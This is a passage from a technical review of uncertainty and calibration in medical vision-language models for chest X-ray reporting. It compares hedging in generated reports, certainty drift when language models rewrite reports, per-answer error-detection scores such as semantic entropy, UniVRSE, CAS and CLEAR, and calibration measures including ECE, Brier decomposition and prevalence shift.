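UR2-MLLM starts from the same model but looks again at any region about which it expresses doubt. It outputs the region's coordinates and inserts pointers to the matching image patches into its reasoning before it continues. Chen and colleagues trained it on 101,457 images with 542,834 boxed phrases, then on about 1,900 reasoning examples, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewards it when the region it revisits matches what it writes about that region. Its RadGraph F1 was 21.5, two points above CURV's. On IU X-ray, which it had not trained on, the lead shrank to 0.3 points.

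Checking whether the model looks again at the right cases is a more direct test of its doubt. According to Chen and colleagues, 35% of the test cases needed a second look. Before reinforcement learning, the model revisited 25.5% of all cases and 25.6% of those that needed it, which is no better than revisiting at random. Afterwards it revisited 51.6% of all cases and 64.3% of those that needed it. About 44% of its revisits were therefore warranted, against 35% by chance, so training had improved its selection of cases only modestly. An appendix gives the final revisit rate as 74.5%, and at that rate random revisiting would catch more of the cases that needed a second look than the model did. The higher figure may be a mistake, since it equals 100 minus 25.5.

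The hedges are partly artificial. For the reasoning examples, Chen and colleagues had a text-only language model rewrite sentences so that each contained one of twelve hedging terms, and if it failed twice, a simple rule inserted "may". The trained model then used "appears" 8.1 times per thousand words, compared with 2.0 in radiologists' reports, and "suggestive of" 4.7 times, compared with 0.5. In an example that the paper presents as a success, the model reasons that mild cardiomegaly "may indicate an enlarged heart", even though cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart.

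Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hedging words are a coarse signal of diagnostic uncertainty and suggest using radiologists' confidence ratings or calibrated probabilities instead. Better ratings would help with hedges that express no real doubt, but they would still measure the radiologist's doubt.

### Whose doubt is it?

When radiologists hedge, they express uncertainty about what the film shows. Someone reading a model's draft also needs to know how likely that model is to have misread the film, and the radiologists who wrote the training reports had no information about that.

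A small pneumothorax may be visible only as a thin line near the top of the lung. A radiologist looking at the full-size image sees the line and writes "small left pneumothorax" without a hedge. The model gets a shrunken copy in which the line has disappeared. If 90% of the reports for training images that look the same after shrinking say "no pneumothorax" and 10% say "small pneumothorax", supervised training teaches the model to produce those two phrases in those proportions. It doesn't teach the model to write "possible pneumothorax", because none of those reports did.

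The model's uncertainty then shows only in its answer probabilities. A reader of any one draft sees "no pneumothorax" stated as firmly as a radiologist would state it about a film that clearly shows none. This is the dangerous kind of divergence, and it arises even though the model has perfectly imitated the reports it was trained on.

A model may also hedge when it has read the image well. For example, it may reliably detect a dense opacity and still write "possible pneumonia", because radiologists often hedge about pneumonia. That hedge may suit the diagnosis, but the reader can't judge from it how well the model read the film.

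Hedges that a model learns by imitating radiologists can still flag an ambiguous image, because a film that is unclear to radiologists will usually be unclear to the model too. These hedges will tend to miss cases where the film is clear but the model reads it poorly.

Sharma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the radiologists' readings and cursor traces, then gave it damaged X-rays. It noted the poor quality of every blurred image and 90% of the low-resolution ones, while MedGemma 1.5 did so for 20% and 12%. Not all of this came from the training, because Qwen3-VL already flagged every blurred image and 62% of the low-resolution ones beforehand. A version trained on the radiologists' words without the cursor traces flagged only 30% of the low-resolution images, fewer than the original model did.

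When asked to interpret an X-ray without one attached, all of these models, including the two trained on radiologists' reasoning, reported abnormal findings every time. Radiologists only interpret images they have, so the 103,592 examples of their reasoning don't show how to respond when the image is missing.

Predicting the two kinds of doubt separately is one way to keep them apart. Sharma and colleagues trained their model to estimate from an X-ray how often radiologists would disagree with each other, and how often three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5) would disagree with radiologists. The average estimates were within five percentage points of the actual averages, but a model could do that by giving nearly the same estimate for every X-ray.

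Across individual findings, predicted disagreement between AI and radiologists rose and fell with the real rates, from about 20% for consolidation to 50% for normal films. Predicted disagreement among radiologists did not follow the real rates. Readers disagreed least about normal films, at 26.4%, yet the model predicted the most disagreement there, at 39.2%. The model seems to have learned which findings AI gets wrong better than which ones radiologists disagree about, but it was predicting the mistakes of three other models rather than its own. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* instead attaches a numeric confidence to the report or to each sentence.

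### What rewriting does to a hedge

A hedge that follows the image can still be lost when the report is rewritten. Hospitals and patients use language models to shorten reports or put them into plain language, and these models usually receive only the text. When they do, any certainty they add can't come from the image.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. They took 800 sentences from MIMIC-CXR reports, half with a hedge, and had five language models paraphrase each one or simplify it for a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version sounded more certain, with neither version labeled as the original.

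Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 24% to 38% of the sentences, depending on the model, and simplifying changed 13% to 27%. Four of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often. In one case, a radiologist gave COPD as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

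Judging certainty is subjective, and 129 people recruited online to check 240 pairs of texts agreed only weakly with one another. GPT-5.4 mini was closer to their average than a typical participant was, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the general public, but doctors might judge the same sentences differently. The check also covered only paraphrases and news-style rewrites, not the versions simplified for patients.

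The changes add up when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A report might go through several versions, for example a draft, a summary, a letter to the family doctor and an explanation for the patient. A larger model doesn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the sentences in a single paraphrase, compared with 29.1% for the much smaller Haiku.

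The rates were much lower, 2% to 5% of sentences, when the models rewrote the whole findings section of a report. This may be partly because most sentences in a report have no hedge to lose. The lower rates still matter because a patient receives the whole report. If changes occurred independently, a ten-sentence report would have an 18% to 40% chance of containing at least one changed sentence. Belem and colleagues have not yet validated the whole-report method against human judgments, and they didn't test summaries of radiology reports, which also require choosing which hedges to leave out.

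Changing "may represent pneumonia" to "you have pneumonia" can lead to a course of antibiotics and considerable worry for the patient. It may also remove the apparent reason for a follow-up scan. Radiologists often hedge because the film can't settle the question, but the referring doctor, who knows the patient's symptoms, may be able to. A flat statement suggests the question is already settled. The doctor also can't tell from the text whether the certainty came from the radiologist, the model that drafted the report or the one that summarized it.

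One obvious remedy is to tell the model to preserve certainty, but Belem and colleagues tested this only on scientific text. When they combined that instruction with two others, the share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, which removes the overall bias, but a paraphrase could still change a "may" in a patient's report to an "is".

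## Can the disagreement be scored for a single case?

Test-set averages can show that a model tends to be overconfident, but a doctor needs to know whether to trust a particular answer. Ideally, software would measure the linguistic and visual uncertainty of each case separately and report the difference. There is no agreed, independent measure of visual uncertainty, so researchers instead compute a risk score for each answer and test whether wrong answers get higher scores than right ones. They usually report this as an AUROC for detecting errors.

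An answer can have a high risk of error without any divergence between its stated confidence and the image. "Possibly an effusion, 55%" should get a high risk score on a hazy film, although the wording fits the image perfectly. The same score doesn't distinguish that answer from a needless hedge about an obvious effusion. At best, these methods can detect only confident errors.

### Asking the same question again

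Researchers first developed semantic entropy for text-only models. It groups a model's repeated answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Wienholt and colleagues' radiology filter uses the discrete form, which needs only the text of the answers because it just counts how many fall in each group.

Their filter improved accuracy on the questions it kept, but it can miss wrong answers that the model gives consistently. In one of their examples, GPT-4o wrongly answered "Noncontrast MRI" and got a score of 0.0, meaning that all 15 samples agreed. On the questions about abnormalities, the stricter filter let through 7 of GPT-4o's 108 wrong answers and 28 of GPT-4.1's 109. It kept only 3 of GPT-4.1's 16 right answers, so that model's wrong answers were, if anything, slightly more likely to pass than its right ones.

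This is a known limit of the method. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) notes that Farquhar and colleagues' original work on semantic entropy already treated confident errors as a separate problem.

The reason is easiest to see for a yes/no question that the model answers right away, because each sample is then a random draw from the model's answer probabilities. If "no effusion" has a probability of 97%, all 15 samples will agree 63% of the time ($0.97^{15}$), whether the 97% came from the film or from a habit of answering "no". Sampling 15 times takes 15 times the compute and only estimates the answer probability, without showing where it came from.

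When the probability is available, reading it directly may work better. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight scores on 12 VLMs, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions about eight types of medical image. The probability of the chosen letter, which takes a single run, was among the best scores at ranking errors for 11 of the 12 models. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, its AUROC was 0.72, against 0.66 for semantic entropy over ten answers. The comparison is a little unfair to semantic entropy, because Fazla and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens. Both settings make repeated answers agree more often than they would if sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities.

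The probability of a free-text answer also depends on how many other ways there are to phrase it. In *UniVRSE*, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared average token probability with semantic entropy on open-ended questions from VQA-RAD. For MedGemma, token probability ranked errors worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41, while semantic entropy reached 0.72. So answer probability seems the better choice for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, provided the model's maker discloses it, and semantic entropy seems better for answers in sentences. Neither measure shows whether a confident answer came from reading the image or from guessing.

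### Changing the image slightly

Liao and colleagues try to close that gap by collecting two sets of ten answers, one for the original image and one for a copy with added noise. They group all the answers by meaning. If $P$ holds the share of each group for the original image and $P'$ the shares for the noisy copy, they compute

$$P_{\text{dis}}=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl((1+\lambda)P-\lambda P'\bigr)$$

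and use the entropy of $P_{\text{dis}}$ as the risk score. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, controls how much the noisy copy counts. If noise makes an answer less common, the subtraction boosts that answer and the entropy falls. An answer that holds up equally well under noise gets no boost, on the theory that the model wasn't using the image much.

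The example below applies the formula to an effusion question with two possible answers. It uses simple shares to show the effect, whereas the method weights each answer by its probability.

| Share answering "effusion", original image | Share answering "effusion", noisy copy | Semantic entropy | UniVRSE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 90% | 0 | 0.54 |
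| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The contrast separates the top two rows, which semantic entropy can't do. It also flags the answer in the third row, which repeated sampling would pass as perfectly safe. But in the bottom row every answer means the same thing, so there is only one group, with probability 1, and the score is zero. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time despite the noise, that answer gets the lowest possible risk score, even though this is the error the method is meant to catch.

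The opposite mistake is also possible. A large effusion is still visible through moderate noise, so a model that reads it correctly may be placed in the second row and look riskier than a model whose answer gets worse with the noise.

In practice the contrast helps a little. UniVRSE beat semantic entropy in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, usually by about two points of AUROC. The gain was 4.4 points for MedGemma on VQA-RAD, but Liao and colleagues used the noise level that worked best for that model and dataset, so some of the gain may come from tuning. They also applied the method to reports by splitting a draft into claims and writing a question for each. For MedGemma's reports the AUROC was only 0.59 on one dataset and 0.63 on the other.

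Huy and colleagues use noise more directly. Their score, Visual Semantic Entropy, takes one answer for each of ten slightly noisy copies and groups the answers by meaning. It then picks a typical answer $p_k$ for each group and adds up the distances in meaning between groups:

$$u=\sum_{k\neq k'} w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'})$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. A split between "bag" and "pouch" therefore counts for less than a split between "bag" and "dog".

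The benefit depends on the pictures. On a set of deliberately misleading pictures, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.535 with semantic entropy to 0.650, but for Gemma 3 it rose only from 0.660 to 0.665. Huy and colleagues also checked whether the noise has to fall on the relevant objects. For Qwen2.5-VL on everyday photographs, the AUROC was 0.711 without noise, 0.752 with noise only outside the objects that the question and answers mention, and 0.791 with noise only on those objects. So about half of the improvement came from noise where it shouldn't matter, which suggests that the score partly measures general instability. Huy and colleagues did not test the score on medical images, where a little noise could also hide a faint finding.

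### Changing only the colors

Noise destroys some information, so a changed answer may be reasonable. A change of color scheme avoids this problem. A radiograph is a grid of brightness values, and software can display it in gray or in a color scale such as purple to yellow without changing which areas are brighter. Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, showed 64 chest X-rays in gray and five color schemes to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B, and told the models to ignore the colors. They asked three times under each scheme. Their measure takes the total disagreement and subtracts the disagreement that occurs even when the colors stay the same:

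$$\mathrm{MCD}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

$H$ is entropy, $p_k$ is the distribution of answers under color scheme $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average distribution over all $K$ schemes. If a model always answers "yes" under three of six schemes and always "no" under the other three, the MCD is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If its answers are split between "yes" and "no" in the same proportion under all six, the MCD is zero.

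On one X-ray, Claude's answer to whether part of the lung had collapsed depended on the color scheme. It gave one answer under three schemes and the opposite answer under the other three, and its answer was the same on all three tries under each scheme. Six further tries in gray also agreed with each other. Across the set, 20 X-rays got answers that were fixed under each scheme but differed between schemes. The six gray repeats agreed on all 20, so semantic entropy would have given those answers a perfect score.

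Claude's majority answer for the grayscale image changed under at least one color scheme on 29 of the 64 X-rays, whereas resampling alone would have changed about 4. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 16 and about 5. Gemini's 14 changes were within the range expected from resampling. Most of Qwen's changes were refusals to answer. It refused 27% to 38% of the time in color, depending on the scheme, and 8% in grayscale.

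Recoloring was not a promising way to find errors, despite these results. Vohra and colleagues compared it with asking again the same number of times, for four models on three sets of images. Recoloring was reliably better at ranking errors in one of the twelve comparisons, Claude on SLAKE. In the eight comparisons on medical images, the model's stated confidence, which takes a single call, ranked errors slightly better than recoloring, though none of those differences was statistically clear.

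One reason may be that the models did poorly on the chest X-rays. Half of the X-rays had the finding, and the models got only 54% to 69% right on the grayscale images, judged against labels that software extracted from reports. If a model is close to guessing, its stable answers are nearly as likely to be wrong as its unstable ones. Sensitivity to color shows that something irrelevant affects the answer, but an answer that stays the same when the color changes can still be wrong.

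### Rewording the question

A question's wording can also change while its meaning stays the same, but this needs some care because rewording tends to affect a model more than altering the image does. Huy and colleagues compared the two on everyday photographs, using a model that represents an image and a question together as one list of numbers. Paraphrases moved that representation more than four times as far as image noise did. A score computed by varying both at once will therefore mostly measure sensitivity to wording.

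Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, asked whether software could spot fragile answers without doing any rewording. They used a version of MedGemma that they had trained to answer consistently, and 861 yes/no questions about chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with about five paraphrases of each. The score comes from one run on the original question. If $p$ is the probability of "yes", it is

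$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which peaks at $p=0.5$ and falls toward zero as the model becomes sure either way. At least one paraphrase changed the answer to 114 of the questions, and the score predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.823. It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.862.

This link is expected because a small shift in confidence is enough to change an answer that starts close to 50%, as when the finding on an X-ray is covered. Some paraphrases do reverse the right answer, for example when "Is there an effusion?" becomes "Can you rule out an effusion?", but excluding these paraphrases made almost no difference.

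Filtering by entropy still misses confident errors. When Sadanandan and Behzadan accepted only the 80% of answers with the lowest entropy, the error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3%, but about 23 of the original 74 errors remained. Rewording the question wouldn't expose many of these either, because they are far from the point where the answer would change.

High scores for predicting changed answers can also mislead. Before any extra training, LLaVA-RAD answered "yes" to 89.6% of the PadChest questions. Its answers rarely changed, and entropy identified the few that did with an AUROC of 0.95, but a model that nearly always answers "yes" is no use to a doctor.

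Fazla and colleagues made a harsher change to the question, replacing the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which then became the right choice. Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, depending on the model, but the uncertainty scores barely rose. The scores on the original questions partly predicted which correct answers would become wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the probability of the chosen letter predicted this with an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC was 0.80 when they added "None of the options is correct" but left the right answer in place.

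### Taking the evidence away

Wu and colleagues go further and test models without a valid image. The models stayed fairly confident on average, but their confidence dropped more for some answers than for others. The team's score, Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity (CAS), uses that variation. For each yes/no question, the model first answers with the real image. The software then records the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with no image and with a black, a noisy and a blurred image.

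Let $\hat y$ be the model's answer and $\bar y$ the opposite one, with $p^0$ for probabilities on the real image and $p^c$ for those in counterfactual condition $c$. The support shift is the change in the log probability of the answer:

$$a^c=\ln p^c(\hat y)-\ln p^0(\hat y)$$

The margin shift compares what happens to the two answers:

$$b^c=\bigl[\ln p^0(\bar y)-\ln p^c(\bar y)\bigr]-\bigl[\ln p^0(\hat y)-\ln p^c(\hat y)\bigr]$$

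Rearranging the terms shows that this is the change in the log-odds of the model's answer. Three imaginary cases show how the two measures differ:

| Probability with the real image | Probability with a black image | Support shift | Margin shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.021 | −0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.865 | −3.35 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | −0.050 | −3.96 |

If an answer's probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.93, the image contributed little to it. If the probability falls to 0.40, the answer depended on the image. The bottom row is less clear because the support shift is tiny, with both probabilities close to 1, but the odds fall from 999:1 to 19:1.

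CAS condenses these measurements into nine numbers. They include the average, largest and smallest value of each shift, how much probability the answer keeps without valid evidence, and how often the answer stays the same. A logistic regression, a statistical model for yes/no outcomes, then converts the nine numbers into a risk of error.

Averaged over seven models and three datasets, CAS detected errors with an AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.575 for the best sampling-based method in the summary table and 0.616 for the true-or-false self-check. If a hospital wanted at most 10% errors among the accepted answers, it could accept answers to about half of the questions on average with CAS, 18% with that sampling method and 31% with the self-check. CAS also found errors that sampling missed. Among the answers that a sampling-based score rated as safer than average, 31.8% of those with a high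 CAS risk were wrong, compared with 11.1% of those with a low CAS risk.

Wu and colleagues fitted the regression on questions with known answers and tested it on held-out questions from the same dataset. A hospital would have to collect its own labeled cases, and nobody has shown that the weights carry over to a new hospital or a different model. The improvement over sampling is also sometimes uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval includes zero in 7 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, including all three with MedGemma. One of the datasets has only 64 questions.

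A deeper problem is that the margin shift partly measures how confident the model was on the real image. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.999 has much further to fall than one that starts at 0.60. Wu and colleagues compared the fifth of answers with the lowest CAS risk to the fifth with the highest. The average margin shift was −7.6 in the low-risk group and −1.1 in the high-risk group. Without valid evidence, the low-risk answers kept an average probability of 0.60 and the high-risk answers 0.52. The low-risk answers fell further but still ended higher, so they must have started higher.

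The margin shift was the strongest part of CAS, with an AUROC of 0.711 when used alone, compared with 0.605 for the support shift. It's hard to know how much of that comes from the counterfactual images, because the summary table doesn't include the plain answer probability. Sadanandan and Behzadan got 0.862 from that probability on their chest X-ray questions, though with a different model and dataset.

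The most intuitive test, how often the answer stayed the same without the image, detected errors barely better than chance (AUROC 0.538). An answer that matches the language prior is often right, and a model may read a normal film correctly and still give the same answer to a blank one.

### Finding the weak phrase in a report

CAS can't score the many claims in a report because they aren't answers to yes/no questions. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLEAR, a method that scores each phrase of a draft report separately. A second model locates the part of the image that a phrase seems to describe, the software blurs that part, and the VLM writes the report again. CLEAR then checks whether the phrase is still there, whether its wording has become negative or hedged, and how much worse it fits the blurred image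 according to a separate image-text model. A small statistical model combines these results into a risk score for the phrase.

For MedGemma's reports on MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR detected unsupported phrases with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for an earlier version of UniVRSE and 0.73 for semantic entropy. CLEAR had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The scores may be too high for all the methods because of how the reference labels were made. Two language models compared the drafts with the original reports, and Zou and colleagues kept only the labels on which both agreed, which probably removed many of the hard cases.

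Blurring works best for a finding with a specific location in the image. "No pleural effusion" has no lesion to blur, and a model may keep making a correct statement of this kind however the image is changed. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that true negative and widespread findings may respond only weakly, so they don't treat persistence alone as a sign of error. A typical chest X-ray report lists many absent findings, so this limitation affects a large share of the text.

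Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026) observe in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* that most words in a sentence don't need the image. In "There is a small effusion on the left", a model could produce "there is a" from grammar alone, so a doctor learns nothing from its certainty about those words. For each token, they compare the model's probabilities with and without the image, and give the token's uncertainty more weight where the two differ. They use dependence on the image to decide how much each word counts, whereas Wu and colleagues use it as a measure of risk. They tested the method on general rather than medical images, and it often improved on the usual token-based scores.

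### Comparing an image reader with a text reader

All the methods so far infer the role of the image by changing something and asking the model again. A model with separate parts for image and text allows a direct comparison of their predictions. *MedUncertainVLM* (2026) describes one such system, which assigns 14 diagnostic labels to a chest X-ray and its report. One branch makes predictions from the image and another from the text, and the system refers a case to a radiologist when the two sets of predictions differ by more than a learned threshold.

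On 5,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, disagreement between the branches predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for disagreement among an ensemble of several separately trained copies of the model. Referring the most uncertain 19.4% of cases raised the system's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, from 84.1% to 90.3%.

This study is the closest match to divergence, but its text is a report that already exists. A disagreement therefore shows that the film and the report don't match. That helps catch a misfiled report, but it doesn't show that a model's own wording goes beyond what it perceived. The usual labels for MIMIC-CXR also come from software that reads the reports. If the study used those labels, the text branch had a large advantage, and a disagreement would mostly mean that the image branch was wrong.

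A VLM that writes free text has no separate text branch to compare. The nearest equivalent is to give a different model the same question and compare the answers. Liao and colleagues tested this, and for MedGemma on VQA-RAD it detected errors less well than semantic entropy did (AUROC 0.65 against 0.72). They found that it works badly when the checking model is weaker than the one it checks. Two VLMs may also share the same language prior. An image-only classifier wouldn't have that problem, but the vision-only reference of Lotfinia and colleagues was no more accurate than the best VLMs on chest X-rays, so using it as a check would produce many false alarms.

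### Cost, access and blind spots

| Method | Model runs for one answer | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability or its entropy | 1 | Token probabilities | Confident errors |
| Semantic entropy | 15, plus up to 210 comparisons of meaning | Text only | Wrong answers that the model repeats |
| UniVRSE | About 20, plus grouping | Token probabilities | Wrong answers that survive noise every time |
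| Visual Semantic Entropy | 11, plus grouping | Text only | Wrong answers that survive noise every time |
| Recoloring | 6 | Text only | Errors that don't depend on color |
| CAS | 5 | Token probabilities and labeled cases | Anything other than a yes/no answer |
| CLEAR | At least 1 more report for each phrase | Text, a model that locates findings and an image-text model | Errors about findings with no clear location |
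| Branch disagreement | Several trained copies | A model with separate branches | Errors that both branches make |

The AUROCs in this section can't be compared directly because the studies used different models, questions and definitions of an error. A score with an AUROC of 0.86 on yes/no questions about one kind of film could do much worse on open-ended ones. Most closed commercial models don't provide token probabilities, which leaves only the text-only methods. In the recoloring study, the commercial models answered so consistently when the images were gray that asking again gave almost no warning on some image sets.

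The scores also tend to fail on the same types of image. Fazla and colleagues broke down the results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model they tested, by type of image. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones best on MRI, where the model got 69.3% of the questions right. On endoscopy and tissue slides, where it got about a third right, none of the eight scores had an AUROC above roughly 0.60. The pattern was weaker for some other models and reversed for one combination of model and score. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a score that works on MRI will also work on tissue slides, and the score may be least able to find mistakes on the types of image where the model makes the most.

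## Can a model be well calibrated without using the image?

A model can be well calibrated without using the image. If 10% of the chest X-rays at a hospital show a pleural effusion, a program that gives every patient a 10% chance of effusion is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses none of the X-rays. Calibration alone shows only that a model's probabilities are right on average for some group of patients, not that the model based a particular patient's probability on that patient's X-ray.

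### A perfect score for a constant

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 films, and 100 of them show an effusion. Model A gives every film a 10% probability of effusion. It therefore always answers "no effusion" with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0.

Model B uses the films. It assigns an 80% probability of effusion to 100 of them, and 80 of those have one. It assigns 2.2% to the other 900, and 20 of those have one. Both probabilities match the observed rates, so its ECE is also 0. A doctor would prefer Model B, even though the two models have the same ECE.

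*JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a calibration method for classifiers, describes a variant of this trick that works on a real model. Replacing every confidence value with the classifier's average accuracy brings the ECE to zero without changing any answers.

On a finite test set, a constant forecast can even have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the true probabilities. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who always gives 50% has an ECE that shrinks toward zero as the number of cases grows, while one who reports the true probability of every case has an ECE of at least 1/3. This can happen when few cases share the same forecast. If only one film is given a 60% chance of showing an effusion, the outcome will differ from the forecast by 0.4 or 0.6, even if 60% was exactly right. Grouping cases into wide bins reduces the problem, but it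 can still occur in small test sets.

### What the Brier score adds

Model A has a Brier score of 0.090 and Model B has one of about 0.036, so this measure does separate them. To see why, it helps to split the score into three parts, as Murphy did in 1973. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Group the films by the probability the model gave them. Group $m$ has $n_m$ films, the model gave them all the probability $f_m$, and a share $o_m$ of them turned out to have an effusion. The share in the whole set of $N$ films is $\bar o$. Then

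$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_m n_m(f_m-o_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_m n_m(o_m-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, reliability is an error term, so zero is best. It resembles ECE with squared gaps. Resolution measures how well the model sorts patients into groups that differ in how often they have the finding, so higher is better. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the patients and is largest, at 0.25, when half of them have the finding.

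Both models have a reliability of 0 and the same base-rate uncertainty of 0.090. Model A has a resolution of 0 because it puts everyone in one group. Model B has a resolution of 0.054, which accounts for the whole difference in their Brier scores.

Always forecasting the base rate gives a score equal to the base-rate uncertainty. A model's confidence scores better than that only if its resolution is larger than its reliability error, and an overconfident model can easily fail this test. In Siegert's example, an event has one of six equally likely probabilities, from 5% to 55%. The forecaster reports the first five correctly but says 100% whenever the true figure is 55%. Despite being right about five of the six probabilities, the forecaster scores 0.215, slightly worse than the 0.210 from always saying 30%.

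Resolution doesn't prove that a model uses the image either. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 films are portable X-rays of bedridden patients, 30% of whom have an effusion, and the other 800 are upright films with a rate of 5%. Model C receives the film type from the request form but not the film itself. It assigns an effusion probability of 30% to each portable film and 5% to each upright film. Its ECE is 0, its resolution is 0.010, and its AUROC for detecting effusions is 0.72.

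Model C also passes a stricter test, described in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), which requires a model to be calibrated within subgroups as well as overall. Model A fails this test because 10% is wrong for both types of film, while Model C is right for both. Model C could fail only if the subgroups depended on something that the form leaves out.

### When the patients change

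If we move the models to a chest clinic where 40% of patients have an effusion, Model B still has 80% sensitivity and 97.8% specificity, so it detects effusions just as well as before.

| Model and share of films with an effusion | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| B, 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.036 |
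| A, 40% | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.330 |
| B, 40% | 0.12 | 0.015 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 0.098 |

Model A is now off by 30 points on every film. Model B uses the image but is also miscalibrated. An effusion is present in 96% of the films it rates at 80% and, more dangerously, in 12% of the films it rates at 2.2%. A doctor who ruled out an effusion at a rating of 2.2% would have been wrong about once in 45 films at the old hospital and would now be wrong about once in eight.

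If the clinic knows its own rate, the repair is simple. Convert each probability to odds and multiply by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

$$\frac{0.4/0.6}{0.1/0.9}=6$$

Multiplying the odds by 6 raises Model B's 80% (4 to 1) to 96% (24 to 1) and its 2.2% to 12%, and both now match the outcomes. But the same correction raises Model A's 10% to 40%, which makes Model A perfectly calibrated again even though it doesn't use the image.

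Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the problem on 30 medical image classification tasks, from X-rays to colonoscopy. They trained ordinary image classifiers, then drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration got worse as the class mix moved further from the balanced set used in development.

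Temperature scaling, probably the most popular way to recalibrate such networks, wasn't enough. It divides all the model's raw scores by one number, which for a yes/no question moves all the probabilities toward 50% or all of them away from it. This fails for Model B, whose 80% has to move away from 50% while its 2.2% has to move toward it. When Godau and colleagues also added a constant for each class and weighted the fit by the expected rates, the calibration error stayed near zero. Their method needs only an estimate of the local rates, not labeled local images. Of the 53 papers they found using the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

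A similar correction worked on a model that reads electrocardiograms, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. Adding one constant per condition, based on how common the condition was in the training data, cut the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 0.251 to 0.014. The calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, hardly changed.

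All of this assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. Godau and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore changes in how the disease appears or how the images are taken. A chest clinic may see larger effusions and more portable films, so Model B's sensitivity and specificity would change as well. Methods that certify an upper limit on the error rate have a related weakness, because their guarantee applies only to patients like those used to set the limit.

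In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether the calibration method that works best on one dataset also works best on others. They used models that match an image to one of several written labels instead of generating text, and tested them on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. For each model, they ranked seven methods by ECE on one dataset and again on outside datasets. The average rank correlation over 30 comparisons was −0.06, so on average the first ranking did not predict the second. None of the 30 comparisons showed significant agreement, but with only seven methods to rank, few could have. Accuracy was not a reliable substitute for measuring calibration either, because some methods improved both while others improved one and worsened the other.

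### How medical models score

The contrast between Model A and Model B also appears in real results. Fazla and colleagues' June 2026 benchmark of 12 VLMs on multiple-choice medical questions reports both ECE and AUROC for each of eight uncertainty scores. Molmo-72B had the lowest ECE, 0.108, with a score based on how much its repeated answers differed in meaning. That score's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.55, barely better than guessing, so a hospital choosing by calibration alone would have picked one of the least informative model-score pairs. The highest AUROC, 0.72, came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B's probability for the letter it chose, with an ECE of 0.205.

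Some of these ECEs depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Several of the scores have no natural upper limit, so Fazla and colleagues rescaled them to between 0 and 1 before calculating the ECE. A different rescaling would have given a different ECE but the same AUROC.

The two medical models had the worst calibration overall. MedGemma-4B answered 37.2% of the questions correctly, and the ECE of its letter probability was 0.56. GPT-4.1-Mini's ECE was at least 0.39 with every score, although its AUROC was competitive with the open models'.

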